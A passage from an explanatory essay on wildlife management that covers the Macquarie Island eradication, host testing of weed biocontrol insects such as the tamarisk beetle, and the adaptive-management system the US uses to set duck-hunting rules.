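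Releasing the virus too early in summer would let plants regrow, and the remaining rabbits might then ignore the bait. A release too late in the season would leave the ground covered with dead rabbits when the baiting team arrived, though these would contain no poison. The team released the virus in February 2011 by spreading infected carrots at ten sites. Within three months it had killed an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the rabbits.

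Baiting began on 2 May, a month earlier than the year before, and the weather was better. Helicopters covered the island twice by about 20 June and treated the riskiest areas a third time in July. Crews cleared pellets from around wandering albatross nests and put bait in closed boxes there instead, to kill any mice nearby. Others searched for and buried carcasses.

| | 2010 attempt | 2011 attempt |
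|---|---|---|
| Bait spread | 25 tonnes | 305 tonnes |
| Dead giant petrels found | 323 | 439 |
| Dead skuas found | 230 | 282 |
| Dead kelp gulls found | 385 | 603 |
| Dead ducks found | 22 | 135 |
| All dead birds found | 960 | 1,464 |
| Dead birds found per tonne of bait | 38 | 5 |

Bird deaths per tonne of bait fell by almost 90 percent, even though searchers looked harder in 2011. Part of that fall may have occurred because the first baiting had already killed many of the scavengers. Managers had also changed several things at once, as in 2000, so we can't work out from the totals how much each change helped. Springer and Carmichael give most of the credit to the virus, and their observations support this. Birds had already fed on about three quarters of the pest carcasses before searchers reached them, so burying the remains probably saved few birds. Skuas, large predatory seabirds,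 also pulled dead rabbits out of burrows, where searchers rarely found carcasses.

The carcass count was itself a proxy, and it badly understated the deaths of one species. Searchers identified only 38 dead southern giant petrels in the two years, but the species' breeding numbers fell by about 30 percent. Numbers of breeding northern giant petrels, which made up most of the dead, fell by roughly as much. The southern birds had probably died at sea. Biologists noticed the decline because they had counted nests every year since 1994.

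Springer and Carmichael also describe a conflict with regulators whose only duty was to limit bird deaths. Some permit conditions put protecting birds ahead of finishing the baiting, even though losing one good flying day could have meant another failed season, in which birds died for no benefit. A third attempt would almost certainly not have been funded. Springer and Carmichael ran the project, so they had reason to dislike the conditions, but the conflict was real. A rule based only on this year's bird deaths leaves out the birds that will later live on an island without rats. But concern for threatened birds had also prompted the review, without which the team might have returned in 2011 with much the same plan.

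### Looking for the last rabbits

Springer expected more than a hundred rabbits to survive. Hunters and dogs started work in August 2011, straight after the baiting, because even a few survivors could rebuild the population. Between July and November people found and killed 13 rabbits. Four of them were a recently weaned litter, so the survivors had already started to breed. Monthly counts on the plots had recorded no rabbits since June. If the managers had trusted those counts and ended the work, the project could well have failed.

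The teams kept searching until March 2014 and walked more than 92,000 kilometres. For the last year they also used three more dogs, trained to find rodents, as well as chew sticks and tracking tunnels to detect mice. In April 2014 the parks service declared the eradication a success. The project cost about A$20 million of its A$24.7 million budget and finished a year early.

The island still needs checks for rodents because ships keep arriving. After the baiting, people found mouse droppings in cargo that had reached the island, and in 2014 inspectors in Hobart caught a mouse just before a supply voyage. A dog now searches the cargo at both ends of the trip.

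### Plants and seabirds since the eradication

By 2024, tussock grass on some albatross slopes stood twice as tall as a person, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island’s astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*. Albatrosses have also begun to breed more often, though Cleeland and colleagues' figures, which end in 2014, show only a partial recovery for some species. *Slow recovery of stream invertebrates on subantarctic Macquarie Island* reports that stream invertebrates were slow to return, even though vegetation had regrown substantially by 2016.

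The poison killed skuas, and the eradication also removed rabbits, which had been a major part of their diet for over a century. The number of skua nests fell by almost half, according to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *How rabbit eradication has impacted the brown skua population on Macquarie Island*, but has recently begun to recover. Skuas now hunt mostly penguins. Their numbers may settle below the old level, which depended on introduced rabbits, much as eagle numbers at McDonald Creek depended on kokanee.

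The best evidence on burrowing seabirds comes from *Patterns of recovery in extant and extirpated seabirds* (Bird, Fuller and Shaw, 2024), which compares surveys from 1976–79 with the team's own from 2017–18. Blue petrels, which had survived only on offshore rock stacks, and grey petrels, which had vanished, are both nesting on the main island again. Since the cats were removed, blue petrels have increased by 14 percent a year and grey petrels by 10 percent. White-headed petrels are increasing by only about 1 percent a year, but roughly 80 percent of their nests now succeed, and the island has about 12,800 pairs.

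Rats and mice disappeared partway through this period, so the cats' removal cannot explain all of the recovery. But grey petrels came back 11 years before the rodents were gone, which suggests that removing the cats was enough to start the petrels' recovery. All four species studied still occupy a tiny fraction of the island and will probably take several more decades to return to anything like their original numbers.

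## Testing insects before release against weeds, and the tamarisk beetle

Before releasing insects against weeds, biologists now spend years testing what else the insects will eat. Nobody did this for the cane toad or the rosy wolfsnail. The tests have worked fairly well. But the leaf beetle that the US government released against tamarisk, an invasive riverside shrub, fed only on tamarisk and still caused nests of an endangered bird to fail.

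A summary by EPPO, a plant-health organisation, counts 1,555 such releases up to 2012, using 468 control organisms against 175 plant species in 90 countries. About two thirds of the target weeds came under at least some control.

### How host testing works

Testing starts in the weed's native range, where biologists look for insects that feed on it and record which other plants those insects use. They then list the plants to test, working outwards from the weed's genus to its family and beyond. Close relatives come first because specialised insects recognise hosts by traits, such as chemistry, that related plants tend to share. The list also includes crops and native plants from the region where the insects would be released.

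Biologists run two kinds of feeding trial in quarantine. In a no-choice trial, they shut the insect in with a single test plant, so it must eat that plant or go hungry. In a choice trial, they offer the weed as well. They also check whether the insect can breed on the test plant, because if it can only feed there, its population cannot survive on that plant once the weed is gone.

No-choice trials tend to exaggerate the danger. According to Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, insects accept far more kinds of plant in the laboratory than in the wild, so regulators may reject safe insects. Records from an insect's native range help to correct this. In South Africa, three leaf beetles proposed against invasive nightshades could develop on eggplant in the laboratory. Biologists released them partly because none had ever been a pest of eggplant in its native range. One of the beetles now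 heavily damages its target weed, and the only recorded attack on eggplant was in one private patch.

Choice trials can make an insect look safer than it is. *Bruchidius villosus*, a seed-eating beetle released against broom, attacked a related shrub, tree lucerne, that it had passed over in choice trials. The beetle was probably active at times when the broom had no seeds at the right stage, which left it no choice. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) therefore recommends relying mainly on no-choice trials.

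In the United States, biologists send their test results to the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. APHIS consults outside scientists, other agencies, Native American communities and the public before it decides whether to issue a permit. Testing and permits take 3 to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million, according to Undark. Practitioners also follow a voluntary international code from 1999, reproduced on iBiocontrol, a website about biological control. Its first rule is to make sure the weed is harmful enough to justify a release. Under the code, biologists should also check after the release whether the insect attacks plants that appeared safe in the trials.

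This procedure developed slowly. Until 1960, biologists either ran no tests or checked only that an insect would spare crops. Over the next 30 years, they tested more of the weed's relatives, but usually those from the weed's native region. They have routinely tested plants native to the planned release area only since about 1990.

### The safety record

Two reviews have counted attacks on non-target plants. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, graded each case on a five-step scale from minimal to massive, and treated harm as significant only if it affected the plant's population. Hinz and colleagues found more control organisms that had attacked non-target plants, perhaps partly because they included unpublished reports and some cases that Suckling and Sforza left out as negligible.

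| | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control organisms released | 512 | 457 |
| Recorded attacking non-target plants | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
| Known or likely to reduce a non-target plant's population | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The few serious cases all involved cacti or thistles in the same genus as the target weed. One involved the cactus moth that had cleared prickly pear in Australia. In 1957, biologists released it on Caribbean islands against native prickly pears that people considered weeds. It later reached Florida, on its own or on nursery plants, and now threatens native cacti there, including a critically endangered species. The moth still ate only cacti, but the people who released it had not planned for it to reach the mainland.

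Hinz and colleagues sorted most of the attacks into three types. In collateral damage, insects that have run out of weed chew on unrelated plants nearby for a few days or weeks. In spillover, they feed on the weed's relatives but cannot persist on them once the weed is gone. In a sustained attack, they can live on the non-target plant indefinitely, and this is the type most likely to reduce its population. About a third of the attacks were sustained. Of the control organisms released up to 1960, 12 percent caused sustained attacks, compared with 1 percent of those released between 1991 and 2008.

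The review classes 70 of the 132 cases of attack as predicted or predictable. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant that the insect attacked. In the remaining four, the plant had passed the tests but the insect attacked it anyway. For two of these, including the beetle on tree lucerne, the only tests were choice trials. In the third, biologists released a different population of a moth from the one they had tested. In the fourth, pollen from the weed landed on sunflowers and stimulated a leaf beetle to feed on them.

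However, "predictable" is defined broadly enough to include *Larinus carlinae*, a weevil that eats thistle seeds. Canadian tests on five native thistles suggested that attacks were unlikely, but after its release in 1990 the weevil turned up on several native species. The case counts as predictable because surveys in Europe had already found the weevil on several genera of thistle. In 21 of the 70 predictable cases, the evidence was enough to predict an attack but not its extent. Both were predictable in only 49 of the 132 cases, or 37 percent.

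Attacks have also become rarer, falling from 14.8 percent of releases up to 1960 to 5.3 percent of those from 1991 to 2008. Better testing probably explains much of this, though recently released insects have also had less time to spread and be noticed.

### Few people check afterwards

Most records of control organisms attacking non-target plants come from chance sightings. New Zealand, which probably monitors most thoroughly, had released 50 control organisms by 2008, and eight were known to attack non-target plants. That is 16 percent of those released, but 24 percent of the 33 that biologists had systematically checked.

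Both reviews argue that people would have noticed serious harm. That is plausible for a conspicuous cactus in Florida, but less so for the gradual decline of an obscure herb, which would take years of counting to detect. Hardly anyone has checked whether spillover reduces plant populations. George Heimpel, who studies biological control at the University of Minnesota, told Undark that money is much easier to find while a pest is still a problem.

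Even a low failure rate adds up when a country makes many releases. If each control organism independently had a 0.8 percent chance of seriously harming a non-target plant, the chance of at least one such failure among 50 would be

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. The risk should be lower now, since the 0.8 percent includes insects that biologists released before they tested native plants. New Zealand's surveys have found no major harm to crops or native species.

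### The weevil that ate native thistles

*Rhinocyllus conicus*, a European weevil whose larvae eat thistle seeds, accounted for about half of the attacks on non-target plants recorded in early reviews. Biologists released it in the United States in 1969 against thistles spreading over rangeland. European surveys had already found it on several genera of thistle, and North America has many native thistles. The tests included only one native thistle, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it. Nobody had to test native plants at the time, and the tests did show that crops were safe.

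The weevil now eats the seeds of native thistles, including Pitcher's thistle, which the United States and Canada list as threatened. Population models by the ecologist Svata Louda and others predict that the weevil will make Pitcher's thistle go extinct sooner. There is also evidence that Platte thistle, a sparse native species, has declined locally.

Suckling and Sforza attribute the release to the priorities of the 1960s, when the people in charge cared far more about ranching and crops than about native thistles. If so, the goal was mainly at fault, because a perfect forecast might not have stopped the release. But the biologists also underestimated how heavily the weevil would attack native plants, and some might have objected if they had known. Suckling and Sforza say that regulators would refuse the weevil today, but nobody can recall the weevils already released.

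### A bird that nests in the weed

People brought tamarisk from Eurasia to North America in the 1800s as a garden plant, and also planted it to control erosion. In the early 1900s, dams and canals changed the floods that native cottonwoods and willows need to reproduce, and tamarisk spread along the altered rivers. It burns easily, makes the soil saltier and draws on groundwater. *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles (Diorhabda spp.)* cites an estimate that tamarisk covers at least 360,000 hectares.

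The southwestern willow flycatcher, a small bird that nests in dense thickets near water, lost much of its willow habitat and began nesting in tamarisk too. The US government listed it as endangered in 1995, and the known population was given as about 1,000 pairs in a 2002 recovery plan. According to USDA APHIS's *Moving Tamarisk Leaf Beetles*, just over half of known breeding territories depend on tamarisk or a mixture of tamarisk and native plants. Like the eagles that gathered to eat introduced kokanee, the flycatcher had come to rely on a species introduced by people.

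*Tamarix Biological Control in North America* (Gaffke, Dudley and colleagues, 2022), written partly by scientists from the programme, reports that the biologists knew about this conflict before they released anything and discussed it extensively. They fully tested three of more than 300 insects and other small animals thought to be specific to the tamarisk family, and chose a leaf beetle, *Diorhabda carinulata*. They tried it in cages at ten sites in six states, none of them where flycatchers were known to nest in tamarisk. The first open releases followed in 2001. The plan was to keep the beetle away from nesting areas until managers had restored native trees there.

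The feeding tests correctly predicted the beetle's diet. In 20 years, nobody has recorded it feeding outdoors on any plants other than tamarisks. When beetles were abundant, they attacked athel, a tamarisk that people grow for shade, but the trees usually grew new leaves and the attacks died down.

### A barrier made of day length

Day length, as well as distance, protected the flycatcher. The beetles came from about 44° north in Central Asia, where shortening days mean that winter is close. When the day falls below a critical length, adults stop breeding and prepare to go dormant. Further south, midsummer days are shorter but the warm season is longer, so northern beetles taken there go dormant in the middle of summer, and many die before spring. *Seasonal Timing of Diapause Induction Limits the Effective Range of Diorhabda elongata* (Bean, Dudley and Keller, 2007) predicted that this would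 hinder the beetle south of the 38th parallel, which crosses southern Utah. Most of the flycatcher's range lies south of that line.

But the beetles needed only a small change in their response to day length to breed further south. Ignoring the effect of the atmosphere, the length of a day in hours is

*D* = (2/15) × arccos(−tan *φ* × tan *δ*),

where *φ* is the latitude, *δ* is the sun's angle north of the equator (23.4° at midsummer) and the arccosine is in degrees. The longest day is 15 hours 18 minutes at 44° north, 14 hours 38 minutes at the 38th parallel and 14 hours 29 minutes at 36°20′ north. Bean and colleagues calculated that the beetles would have a breeding season only north of 36°20′, so suppose that 14 hours 29 minutes is their critical day length. At the 38th parallel, days are longer than that for about 38 days a year. If the critical length fell by just ten minutes, the figure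 would rise to about 55. Day length changes very slowly around midsummer, so a slightly different response gives a beetle much more time to breed.

The beetles' critical day length, which triggers diapause, fell within seven years. Bean, Dalin and Dudley (2012), in *Evolution of critical day length for diapause induction enables range expansion*, sampled four sites and found that the size of the drop varied with latitude. At one site, the change was associated with 16 extra days of breeding. The biologists had expected natural selection to let the beetle move south eventually, but not so soon. They had also predicted that it would spread by 1 or 2 kilometres a year, but beetles that ran short of food moved from several kilometres to more than 100 in a year.

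Beetles at the front of the spread have changed in other ways too. In *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion*, Clark, Bitume and colleagues (2022) raised beetles from four original release sites and four sites near the southern edge under the same conditions. Females from the edge were heavier, bred younger and laid more eggs. The team also measured the flight of tethered males. Males from the edge flew more only in some conditions, mainly when they were unmated and had grown up at low density. The sorting process that sped up Australia's cane toads therefore seems to have had only a weak effect on the beetles.

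The first species failed in Texas, so between 2003 and 2013 biologists released about 1.1 million beetles there from three species that could breed further south. All three had reached New Mexico by 2014, but most of these populations later collapsed for unknown reasons.

### How the beetles reached the flycatchers

In 2006 the public works department of Washington County, Utah, collected beetles from a release site elsewhere in the state and took them to St George, on the Virgin River. St George is south of the 38th parallel, and flycatchers nested there. By 2008 the beetles had multiplied and were stripping large areas of tamarisk.

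The county wanted the beetles, and a local partnership that dealt with flooding, water supply and protected species also welcomed them. Beetles also moved south by routes other than St George. Some came down the Colorado River, and genetic evidence shows that others came from Nevada, so they would probably have reached the lower rivers eventually. But the county's transfer brought them to the nesting area before anyone had finished replacing the tamarisk.

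After two conservation groups sued in 2009, the Center for Biological Diversity announced that the government would reconsider the programme (*Agriculture Department Forced to Re-examine Tamarisk Leaf-eating Beetle Program*, 2009). On 15 June 2010 APHIS ended it in 13 states, citing the flycatcher's habitat (Dowdy, *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar*, 2010). It also cancelled permits to move the beetles between states or release them, and warned of fines of up to $250,000.

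The government had tried to protect the flycatcher by leaving New Mexico, Arizona and California out of the 13-state programme, according to the Coeur d'Alene Press. The beetles first encountered nesting flycatchers in Utah, which was also outside the programme. By 2010 the beetles were spreading beyond the permitted releases. By 2018 they had reached wildlife refuges between Needles, California, and Yuma, Arizona, and in 2019 they crossed the Colorado River delta in Mexico.

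Gaffke and colleagues argue that the ban did little to slow the beetles but stopped useful research, including trials in eastern Colorado, far from any nesting flycatchers. They have an obvious interest in the programme, but the beetles' later spread supports their first claim. A second lawsuit, filed in 2013, more directly addressed the remaining problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit filed to protect endangered southwestern willow flycatcher* reported that the plaintiffs wanted the government to plan and pay for native trees to replace the tamarisk.

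### Flycatchers and river plants since 2008

The best evidence on the birds comes from St George, where Utah's wildlife agency has followed nests every year since 2008. Edwards and Woodhouse (2025), in *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Monitoring, May-August 2025*, describe how the effect depended on when the beetles stripped the trees:

| Years | When tamarisk lost its leaves | What happened to the flycatchers |
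|---|---|---|
| 2009 | During peak breeding | 13% of nests succeeded, against 70% in 2008 |
| 2010–12 | After peak breeding | Many moved to sites dominated by willow |
| 2013–17 | After peak breeding | They returned to tamarisk, and over 70% of nests succeeded in 2013 and 2017 |
| 2018–19 | Early July | Breeding success suffered again |

Nests in leafless tamarisk were exposed to predators and heat. In years when the leaves lasted through the breeding season, tamarisk was a good place to nest, perhaps because its dense branches hid nests better than willow did. The beetles' early defoliation in 2018 was especially harmful because several safe years had drawn the birds back to tamarisk.

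The number of territories fell to seven in 2022 and 2023, then recovered to 13 in 2025. That year, eight of 12 nests succeeded, and 11 of the 12 were in areas dominated by native plants. The population is so small that one or two nests can change the success rate a great deal. Other threats make the cause of the decline harder to identify. In 2021, when managers did not trap cowbirds, cowbirds laid eggs in 62.5 percent of the flycatchers' nests. In 2023 a fire burned about 80 percent of the nesting habitat at the birds' most important site. Edwards and Woodhouse do not know why so few females bred between 2020 and 2023.

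The beetle has not caused an obvious collapse in the flycatcher population across the Southwest. Arizona Birds reports that the known population had grown substantially by 2012 and has changed little since, though it remains below the government's recovery targets. Flycatchers could still have declined along rivers with many beetles if gains elsewhere offset the losses.

Results for the vegetation vary just as much. In western Colorado, the beetles killed more than 30 percent of tamarisk plants on average, and up to half at some sites. In Texas, the shrubs grew back after the beetles declined. Native plants recovered better than tamarisk after a flood on the Virgin River, and one long-term study found that coyote willow increased as tamarisk declined. But reptiles and amphibians became scarcer in defoliated areas along the Virgin River. *Long-Term Monitoring Following Tamarix spp. Biological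 Control Suggests Variable Success* reports mixed results at sites up to 22 years after release.

Dams helped tamarisk spread, and USDA APHIS warns that removing the plant is not expected to bring back native trees or raise water tables that dams have lowered. Willows may return without help where some survive nearby and the river still floods. Elsewhere, people have to plant them and supply water.

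### What feeding trials leave out

A feeding trial can show whether an insect will eat a plant, but not what will happen to the animals that live in the weed. Biologists identified the animals living in tamarisk without an experiment, but they had no rule delaying the releases until new habitat was available. Instead, the plan relied on the beetle staying in the north long enough for managers to replace the tamarisk.

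That was a risky safeguard because it depended on a trait that could evolve. Beetles vary in their critical day length, and there was plenty of tamarisk to eat south of the barrier. A beetle that kept breeding a little later in the summer could leave more young, so natural selection steadily weakened the barrier. Measuring the trait every year or two might have given managers some warning. Biologists sampled the four sites seven years after the first releases, and by then people had already taken beetles to St George.

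A change of diet is probably much less likely. Kayri Havens, chief scientist at the Chicago Botanic Garden, told Undark that starving insects can evolve a taste for a slightly different plant. Quentin Paynter, who studies weed control in New Zealand, answered that moving to a plant an insect cannot already use would take several genetic changes and is "vanishingly rare". The tamarisk beetle's record fits Paynter's view so far. Still, Dan Bean, who worked on both day-length studies, said in The Colorado Sun (2020) that the team had been certain the beetles would stay on tamarisk, but that "there's always that question."

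The laboratory trials also gave no way to predict what Washington County would do. Its officials had their own reasons to want less tamarisk, and if a release plan works only when nobody moves the insects, everyone who might move them has to agree to it. Tests also cannot show what people will value in 30 years, as the thistle weevil's history illustrates. Choosing insects that eat very few species at least limits what later generations might regret.

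Stricter rules give weeds and pests more time to do damage. Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues examined five insects that had successfully controlled weeds in the United States, and concluded in *Successes We May Not Have Had* that regulators would probably refuse all five today. Delay would have done harm along the Virgin River too, because tamarisk fires also destroy flycatcher habitat.

Restoring the habitat first would have required an early start. Between 2011 and 2013, crews at St George thinned the tamarisk at a site that flycatchers did not use, planted willows and redirected water into it. Flycatchers have bred there every year since 2021, and in 2025 the site had more territories than any other in the area. Regular breeding began about eight years after the work ended, whereas the beetles started stripping the tamarisk only two years after they arrived. To have willows ready by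 2009, managers would probably have had to plant them around the time of the first open releases, or earlier.

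## Setting duck-hunting rules by adaptive management

In adaptive management, managers predict the effects of each decision, monitor the results and revise the plan on a schedule, so each decision also tests what they believe. Unlike in the Macquarie Island review, they decide beforehand how the results will change the plan.

The ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues set out the approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). They objected to forecasting a project's effects only once, before approving it, because forecasts about ecosystems are often wrong. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, developed the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). He treated each policy as an experiment, so a manager might choose an action partly to learn from the results.

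The best-documented working example of adaptive management is the system for setting duck-hunting rules in the United States. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used it since 1995, mainly for mallards, which make up a large share of the ducks that American hunters shoot.

### A dispute about what hunting does

According to *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests* (1999), the earlier system had no well-defined objectives, ignored uncertainty about what a rule would do, and made poor use of the rules as a way to learn. Federal and state biologists formed a working group in 1992, and the Service adopted the group's proposal soon after a political controversy in 1994.

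Biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting reduces the number of ducks alive the next spring. Suppose 30 of every 100 ducks die each year without hunting, and hunters then shoot 10. If hunting deaths are additive, 30 percent of the other 90 die as well, so 63 survive instead of 70. If hunting deaths are compensatory, the remaining ducks have a better chance of escaping hunger and predators, and about 70 still survive. No population can compensate for unlimited shooting.

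They also disagreed about crowding. If crowding strongly reduces breeding, a population thinned by hunting will raise more young per pair and soon recover. If the effect is weak, recovery takes longer. Combining the two answers to each question gives four models of the mallard population. The Service kept all four and used each year's duck count to adjust how much weight it gave each one.

### Rules, objective and surveys

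The Code of Federal Regulations' *Duck season regulatory alternatives* limits the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service to a choice of four rules in each flyway, an administrative region based on the birds' migration routes. The table shows the rules for the Mississippi Flyway. Its last column gives the share of adult male mallards from the middle of the continent that hunters would probably shoot under each rule, according to the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024).

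| Rule | Season | Ducks per day | Mallards per day | Expected share shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 2 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 4 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 4 | 11.1% |

The figure for a closed season is above zero because Canadians would still hunt.

The objective is to get the largest total harvest over the long term, which requires leaving enough ducks to breed. For many years the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service also had a population goal, most recently 8.5 million mid-continent mallards. An earlier report by the Service explains that a harvest counted for less if it was expected to leave the population below the goal, and that the discount grew with the shortfall. For example, if a rule let hunters shoot a million mallards but was expected to leave 6.8 million, 20 percent below the goal, the harvest might count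 as only 800,000.

Each spring, aircrews count ducks. They also count prairie ponds, because mallards raise more young in wet years. Before the hunting season, biologists put numbered bands on ducks, and the bands that hunters report help show what share of the population they shot. A computer then works out the best rule for every combination of mallard and pond numbers. It adds the harvest expected this year to the harvests that the surviving ducks could support in later years. In the original system, it took a weighted average of these results across the four models.

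### Updating the weights

A model's weight is the probability that managers assign to it. After each survey, the weights change by Bayes' theorem, as *Accumulating evidence in ecology* sets out:

new weight of model *i* = (*w*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ) / (sum of *w* × *L* over all the models).

Here *w*ᵢ is model *i*'s old weight, and *L*ᵢ is the likelihood, or the probability of the survey result if model *i* were right. Dividing by the sum keeps the weights adding up to one.

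In an invented example, two models start with equal weights. After a liberal season, the additive model predicts 7 million mallards and the compensatory model predicts 8 million. The survey count is then 7.2 million. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 million, each model's likelihood is proportional to exp(−*d*² / (2 × 0.6²)), where *d* is the gap between its prediction and the count in millions.

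| | Additive model | Compensatory model |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap between prediction and count | 0.2 million | 0.8 million |
| Relative likelihood | 0.946 | 0.411 |
| Old weight × likelihood | 0.473 | 0.206 |
| New weight | 0.70 | 0.30 |

One survey has raised the probability of the additive model from 50 to 70 percent. If the next year's survey favored the model just as strongly, the probability would reach 84 percent.

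How much managers learn also depends on the rule they chose. After a restrictive season, few ducks have been shot, so the models' predictions differ less. If the additive model predicted 7.8 million ducks, the other model predicted 8 million, and the survey found exactly 7.8 million, the additive model's weight would rise only to 51 percent. *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* makes the general point that settling which model is right has little practical value if they all predict the same outcome.

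### How the weights moved

The four mallard models started with equal weights in 1995. The weights changed little until 1999, when the population had grown more than any model predicted. By the last update, which used the 2019 survey, the two additive models together had 72 percent of the weight. The two models with a weak crowding effect, one of them additive, together had more than 99 percent. *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011) reports that the shift towards additive mortality had already made the harvesting policy more conservative than in the programme's early years.

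The weights only compare the models with each other, so a model's weight can approach 100 percent just because the others predict worse. All four models failed in 1999, which suggested that they had left out something important. The Service also warns that a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with its biology. For example, nesting cover might slowly disappear without any of the models allowing for it. The additive models would then gain weight because they predict fewer ducks, even if hunting had nothing to do with the decline. Koons, Riecke and colleagues (2022), in *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management*, argue for including null models, which leave out the disputed biology. One simple null model forecasts that next year's population will equal this year's. If a more elaborate model cannot predict better than that, its weight is little evidence that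 its biology is right.

In 2022 the Service replaced the four mid-continent models with a single one that estimates the effects of hunting and crowding from the data each year. The new model allows hunting deaths to be partly additive, while the old ones allowed only the two extremes. The calculation of the best rule still accounts for the remaining uncertainty, so the principle is the same, although there are no longer any model weights.

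Managers have also learned about the rules themselves. In 2002 the Service let the moderate and liberal seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It expected the change to raise the share of mallards shot by about 15 percent, but the increase estimated from data up to 2023 was about 4 percent. The Service strongly cautions against relying on this estimate, because nobody compared areas with and without the change.

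### Thirty years of liberal seasons

In practice the rule has hardly varied. The Arkansas Game and Fish Commission says that seasons have been liberal since 1995. The policy became more conservative, but there were always enough mallards and ponds that it still prescribed a liberal season.

Mid-continent mallards rose from 6.9 million in 2005 to 11.9 million in 2016 and then fell to 6.2 million in 2023, all under liberal seasons. An unchanged rule is unlikely to have caused such large swings in both directions. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* cites experts who blame drought and wetland loss for the recent decline. The conservation group has many hunters among its supporters, so it has some interest in that conclusion, but the counts support it.

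Managers cannot tell from the counts how many mallards there would have been under stricter rules. The Service has no experience with the moderate or restrictive rule in its present form, and it estimates their effects by scaling down from liberal seasons. It describes its learning as passive, meaning that it chooses the rule that looks best for the harvest and learns what it can from the result. Walters's approach would also allow managers to try a stricter season in some years or regions to learn its effect. Hunters would then take fewer ducks, and the restriction would be hard to defend when ducks were plentiful. At a 2023 meeting, some managers said that more research and experimentation might have been warranted, according to the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* (2024).

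### Changing the objective

Managers can use the surveys to correct a wrong model, but not to judge whether the objective is right. The Service and the flyway councils, which represent the states, have negotiated several changes to the objective.

In 2003 the councils asked the Service not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. Five years later the Service stopped counting Alaska's mallards as part of that population, so it had to lower the threshold. Subtracting the Alaskan birds gave 5.25 million, but simulations suggested that this threshold would make closed seasons 70 percent more frequent in the Mississippi and Central Flyways. The Service settled on 4.75 million, which it expected to work about as well as the original threshold. The choice was reasonable, but it shows that managers judged the threshold partly by how often it would stop people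 hunting.

A larger change came when the Service dropped the goal of 8.5 million mallards and kept only the long-term harvest. Patterson, in *Change To Federal Mallard Pop Goal and Impact on Seasons*, a discussion on a hunters' forum, dates this to the 2023 report. The table shows part of the policy for 2025, given that the 2024 season was liberal:

| Mid-continent mallards | 4 million ponds | 5 million ponds | 6 million ponds |
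|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| 4 million | Closed | Closed | Restrictive |
| 4.5 million | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| 5 million | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal |
| 5.5 million | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal |
| 6 million or more | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |

The 2024 survey found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the rules for the 2025 season were liberal. The mallard population was then more than a fifth below the old goal. Liberal rules are likely to continue, and HuntingLife reports that the Service's latest analysis points to them in all four flyways for 2027–28.

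Some hunters on the forum suspected that the Service had lowered its standard to keep seasons long. One, who claimed to sit on New Jersey's migratory bird council, said that hunting affects duck numbers less as the number of hunters falls, and that retaining hunters is an overriding goal. An anonymous post is weak evidence of the Service's motives. But dropping a population goal after years of decline looks bad even if the biology supports it, and Patterson thought the same change would have caused less mistrust while mallards were increasing.

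An objective based only on harvest can also lead to surprising policies. At the 2023 meeting, Jamie Ashander presented a simplified version of the mallard model that included climate change. In futures where the ponds were more sensitive to climate, the best policy for the harvest allowed more hunting. This is likely because ducks spared today are worth less to future hunters if there will be fewer ponds for them to breed on. Someone whose goal was to keep mallards abundant might favor stricter hunting limits given the same forecast. Ashander's team noted that the results could differ for ducks that reproduce more slowly or are more sensitive to climate.

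Most managers at the meeting thought the objective balanced harvest and conservation well. Some worried that it left out other things hunters value, such as having a season every year. They broadly agreed that hunters and Indigenous communities were the main stakeholders, but agreed less about the general public. A birdwatcher who wanted as many ducks as possible would probably choose another objective, and more surveys would not settle that disagreement.

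Mallards have also served as a proxy for other ducks. The mallard count still determines the general season in three flyways, but the Atlantic Flyway now bases its season on four other kinds of duck, and several species have their own limits. In 2025, the rules for scaup were restrictive in every flyway while the general season was liberal. Some managers regretted that the programme had not accounted for other species from the start, particularly those that can withstand less hunting.

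### Missing surveys and flat budgets

Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, crews did not fly the main survey in 2020 and covered little of it outside Alaska in 2021. The Service used its models' predictions in place of the missing counts and left the weight on each model unchanged. This kept the seasons on schedule, but the Service could not test the models without new counts.

A change in procedure has also slowed the feedback. The Service once set each autumn's rule after that spring's survey, but it now decides a year ahead. Hunting in autumn 2024 affects the count in spring 2025, which affects the rule for autumn 2026. Simulations suggested that the delay would not reduce performance much, but it left managers less able to react to bad news. After the drought of 2021, biologists in the Mississippi Flyway doubted that a liberal season was appropriate for 2022–23, but the states and the Service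 had never agreed on what would justify changing a rule once it was set.

Scott Boomer and Fred Johnson, who helped build the system, told the 2023 meeting that the system faced an emerging crisis. They argued that it had grown complicated and rigid, which left it vulnerable to shocks such as the pandemic and budget shortfalls. Representatives of the Central Flyway said monitoring budgets had been flat for more than ten years, which amounts to a cut after inflation. The Mississippi Flyway opposed every proposed reduction in the surveys.

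These problems have not undone the programme's main achievement. *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, a review written after 20 years, credits it with reducing the long-standing conflict over hunting rules. People can still argue about the objective or the models, but they have to do so before they know which rule the next survey will lead to.

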